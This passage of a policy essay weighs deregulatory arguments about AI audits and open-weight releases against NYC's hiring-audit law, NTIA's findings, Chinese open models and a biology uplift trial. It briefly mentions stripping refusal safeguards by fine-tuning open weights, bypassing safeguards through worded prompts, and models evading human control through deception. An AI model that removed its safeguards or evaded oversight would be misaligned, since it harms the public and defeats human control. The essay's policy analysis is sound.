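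By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the law allows when there isn't enough historical data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores could not show anything about how the tool treats people. Auditors could also pool data from several employers, so an employer might post an audit based on little or none of its own hiring data.

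The city did little to correct these problems. In December 2025 the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

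Neither study measured what employers spent, so neither confirms Broughel's prediction about cost. The small number of published audits suggests that total spending on them was modest, though companies also paid for legal advice and for audits they never published. *Null Compliance* describes one employer that said it complied with the law by not using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. Whether this was a loss or a benefit depends on how well the tools worked and whether they were biased.

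The law does badly on other parts of Broughel's test. The city set no measurable goal, and the researchers concluded that nobody could tell whether the law was reducing discrimination. In 2026 the city ordered a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees (New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026)). Broughel would have wanted that kind of evidence before the city required audits.

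But the law's main weaknesses come from its leniency. Employers decide whether it covers them, no audit result counts as a failure, and enforcement has relied on complaints from people who may not know that software rejected them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive of audits, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old results. These changes would make the law stricter, and a standard format might also make it easier to follow. New York's experience is strong evidence against this design, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a better audit mandate would work.

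### Who controls the results of a voluntary audit?

Broughel would rather leave most of this to private governance. Not all AI companies agree. In its comment to NTIA, OpenAI said voluntary commitments should be enough for some issues, including testing before release, but it supported licenses for the most capable future models. Goodman lists Anthropic among the commenters who wanted mandatory red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

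A company that volunteers for an audit can usually choose the auditor, limit what the auditor examines and decide whether to publish the findings. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that has worked on testing advanced AI models, told NTIA that internal audits may be necessary when a company can't easily or securely give outsiders enough access. In that case, the center wanted the company to disclose which dangerous capabilities it tests for, how it tests for them and what it would do if it found them. BSA, a software trade group, warned that forcing companies to publish their internal assessments would make the assessments less thorough.

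New York's experience partly supports both sides. Some employers apparently kept audits private, as critics of self-regulation would expect. But they probably did so because they feared publication could hurt them in court, and the same fear could discourage a company from looking for problems at all. One compromise would be to keep internal assessments private but publish a summary of every independent audit, whatever the result.

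Employers could bring about this arrangement without a law by refusing to buy hiring tools from vendors that don't promise in advance to publish their audits. This would work better for defects that hurt the employer, such as scores that don't predict job performance, than for bias, because the applicants harmed by bias don't choose the tool. Employers may even prefer not to know about bias, since evidence of it could increase their legal risk. The case for compulsory publication is therefore stronger for bias than for defects that hurt employers.

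## Releasing model weights

NTIA's second inquiry was about releasing a model's weights, which are its numerical parameters. Users of a closed model send questions to the developer's computers and get answers back. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it.

People who download a model's weights can also change the model. As NTIA explained in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), they can fine-tune it by training it further on new data, which takes far less money and skill than building one. A hospital could adapt a model to its own records without sending them to another company. A criminal could remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, then share the altered copy. Users of closed models can sometimes get past safeguards with cleverly worded prompts,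 but the developer can watch for this and respond.

Nobody can undo a release of model weights, because people who have the files can keep sharing them. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. A closed model can be withdrawn. In 2026, an export-control order from the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). A similar order could stop companies from hosting an open model, but it couldn't delete the copies people already had.

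Under the 2023 executive order, a large model could count as a "dual-use foundation model" if it had dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model counted even if it had safeguards against such uses.

The order's size requirement of tens of billions of parameters was a poor guide to how dangerous a model was. NTIA pointed out that a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that can produce child sexual abuse material, has only 860 million parameters.

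### Broughel's case against licensing

The Competitive Enterprise Institute has no known filing in the 2024 inquiry, so the best guide to its position is *Rules for Robots*. In it, Broughel writes about "open source" AI and doesn't discuss weights specifically. Open source usually also includes the code and some account of the training data, but his argument applies to open weights as well.

Broughel applies his general case against licensing to open-source projects, which often can't absorb costs that large companies can. He argues that licensing would therefore "hobble the nascent open source movement" and protect the large technology companies that the movement might otherwise weaken. He adds that the main aim of licensing proposals "may be" to suppress open-source competition.

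The economic claim is plausible, though his evidence comes from occupational licensing, not AI. A stronger argument than cost is that a license might require a developer to monitor users, fix faults and withdraw a dangerous model, which an open developer can't promise to do however much it spends. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that many existing safety protocols assume this kind of control. A licensing law written with closed models in mind could therefore ban open ones without mentioning them.

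However, many open developers aren't small. NTIA listed Meta, Google and Microsoft among the companies that had released weights, and Meta, which expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024 alone, could afford a license. NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to have much effect on competition between the companies that build the most advanced models, because few can pay for the computing power. It expected more benefit for start-ups that build products on those models. It also warned that a large company can use an open release to entrench itself, by getting others to build on its technology and improve it for free.

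Broughel's claim looks stronger now than it did in 2024. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) describes how the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models at lower prices. Whatever its purpose, a US licensing rule that kept these models out would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from some of that competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar point about domestic rules that penalize open weights.

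The claim about motives is much weaker. Broughel's only source for it is a *Time* article from August 2023 about who should control access to AI. Microsoft and OpenAI did support licensing, but that is as consistent with a sincere concern about safety as with the motives he suspects.

In July 2026 both companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, hosted by Microsoft, that defends open weights. This is some evidence against the idea that they want to crush open models. But they signed it three years later, when their interests may have changed, and the signers object to "premature restrictions" without mentioning licensing. Their motives don't matter much anyway, because a rule can be good even if some of its supporters are selfish.

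### When would the pathogen exception apply?

Broughel allows for legal limits on access to AI software that is likely to lead to "easily accessible methods of producing dangerous pathogens." He doesn't say how likely this must be, or for whom the methods would have to be easy. A model that helps a trained virologist work faster poses a different problem from one that guides a beginner through the whole process.

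As an illustration only, NTIA offered a sample decision grid with a more precise trigger. The grid sorts cases by how much expertise someone would need to make a weapon with AI and how hard the materials would be to get. If suppliers must track purchases of the materials and only someone with a specialized doctorate could make the weapon, the recommended response is to do nothing. If an average person could make it under the same tracking requirement, the options include restricting the models and restricting the materials. Broughel would probably like this approach, since it makes regulators consider alternatives to controlling the software.

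It is also unclear who would decide. In *Free to Prosper* (2025), its agenda for Congress, the Competitive Enterprise Institute opposes a new federal AI agency and an international regulator, and prefers to rely on existing regulatory frameworks. That leaves Congress, the courts and existing agencies. But NTIA said in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks from open-weight models. An existing agency would need to hire people who can test models for biological risks, or rely on the developer's claims about them.

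Timing is a bigger difficulty. Broughel wants Congress to be able to repeal a bad licensing law, and it can, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model. The exception is therefore useful only if someone applies it before the weights are released, which means acting on a prediction.

### Marginal risk and NTIA's decision

Much of the 2024 debate was about what to compare open models with. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) urged NTIA to consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by closed models, other technologies and earlier open models. NTIA adopted the idea.

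Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some harmful task. With search engines and textbooks, 10 of them succeed. Closed models raise the number to 12, and the open models already available raise it to 14. If a new open model would raise it to 15, its marginal risk is one extra success a year. Blocking the release would prevent that one but not the other 14.

The weakness of this approach is that small increases add up, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. If ten successive releases each added one success, the total would rise from 14 to 24, though no single release would look alarming. NTIA also cautioned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another equally unsafe one.

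In July 2024, NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It said that no current model, open or closed, offered more help with weapons of mass destruction than information already on the internet. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Possible actions included licensing before release.

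NTIA particularly wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway," the time it takes open models to match the abilities of the best closed ones. If the lag is a year, tests of today's closed models give the government about a year's warning of what open models will be able to do. NTIA therefore wanted audits of the most capable closed models, which would be compulsory if appropriate and if an agency had the authority to require them.

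CEI and NTIA therefore reached the same answer for 2024, but for different reasons. Broughel presumes that people should be free to release models until someone proves there is a problem, while NTIA made no such presumption and wanted the government to look for the evidence. Without monitoring, nobody could tell when Broughel's pathogen exception applied, though he could object that monitoring is expensive, and NTIA admitted that it could burden small companies and that compulsory disclosures could be intrusive.

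The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted firmer action. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive, and preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The first recommendation is close to NTIA's own. The best argument for the second is that release is permanent, so a mistaken delay does much less harm than a mistaken release. NTIA conceded that evidence of danger might appear only after a model had been released.

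This argument is strong for a high-risk model, and Broughel seems to accept it in his exception for pathogens. But it doesn't establish how risky a model must be to justify restrictions, and setting the threshold too low has drawbacks. NTIA warned that restrictions could slow safety research and push talent abroad. It also pointed out that if other countries able to build such models didn't restrict them, the risks would remain regardless of US policy.

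### Chinese models and the industry letter

That last problem is now much more pressing. According to Stanford HAI, the strongest open-weight models as of August 2026 were both Chinese: Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion. An American licensing law can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights, though it could make the weights harder to use legally in the United States.

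Governments still have some leverage. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work if they target the right chokepoints. Hosting may be one of them, because the largest models need far more hardware than most people own. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most advanced open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. This is only partly reassuring, since those actors are also the most capable of serious harm.

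Some Chinese developers have begun to limit themselves. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it didn't want to advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Z.ai helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, who want developers to set stricter limits before releasing an open model because they can't rely on safeguards afterward. This is the kind of self-regulation Broughel favors, and it happens before release, when limits can still work. But it doesn't bind other developers, and one careless release is enough to make a capability permanently available.

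More than 200 companies and organizations signed the July 2026 letter, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Amazon. Anthropic isn't among them. The signers concede that modified versions of an open model are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that protections should be tied to "real and demonstrated harms." Broughel's test sets much the same standard of evidence.

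Their point about defenders is persuasive for hacking, since a model that finds a software flaw can often help fix it quickly. It is less persuasive for biology, because making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than patching a program, even with AI's help.

### The evidence on biology

The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

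Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. The researchers warn against treating the results as a worst case, partly because newer tools are better.

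The trial used only closed models, so it didn't measure the marginal risk of open weights. This is like measuring the step from 10 successes to 12 in the earlier example, not the step from 14 to 15. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, which made them more like an open model without safeguards. But nobody fine-tuned them for biology, as someone with the weights could.

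The trial's age makes it more relevant to open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so open models have probably reached the level of the ones Hong and colleagues tested. The trial provides little evidence about experts, but it gives no sign that AI at that level makes producing a virus easy for beginners, and on this evidence Broughel's exception wouldn't apply.

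Anthropic's judgments about newer models are more worrying. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated the model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

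These are a company's assessments of its own closed models. They don't show how often a beginner would succeed, or how much an open release would add. They are useful mainly as the kind of early warning NTIA wanted. If the lag stays under a year, an open model could match Opus 5.5 by the autumn of 2027, and its users could remove its safeguards.

A regulator who wanted laboratory evidence before then would have to start soon. Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published the results almost eight months later, in February 2026. A new trial that took as long would use up most of the warning time.
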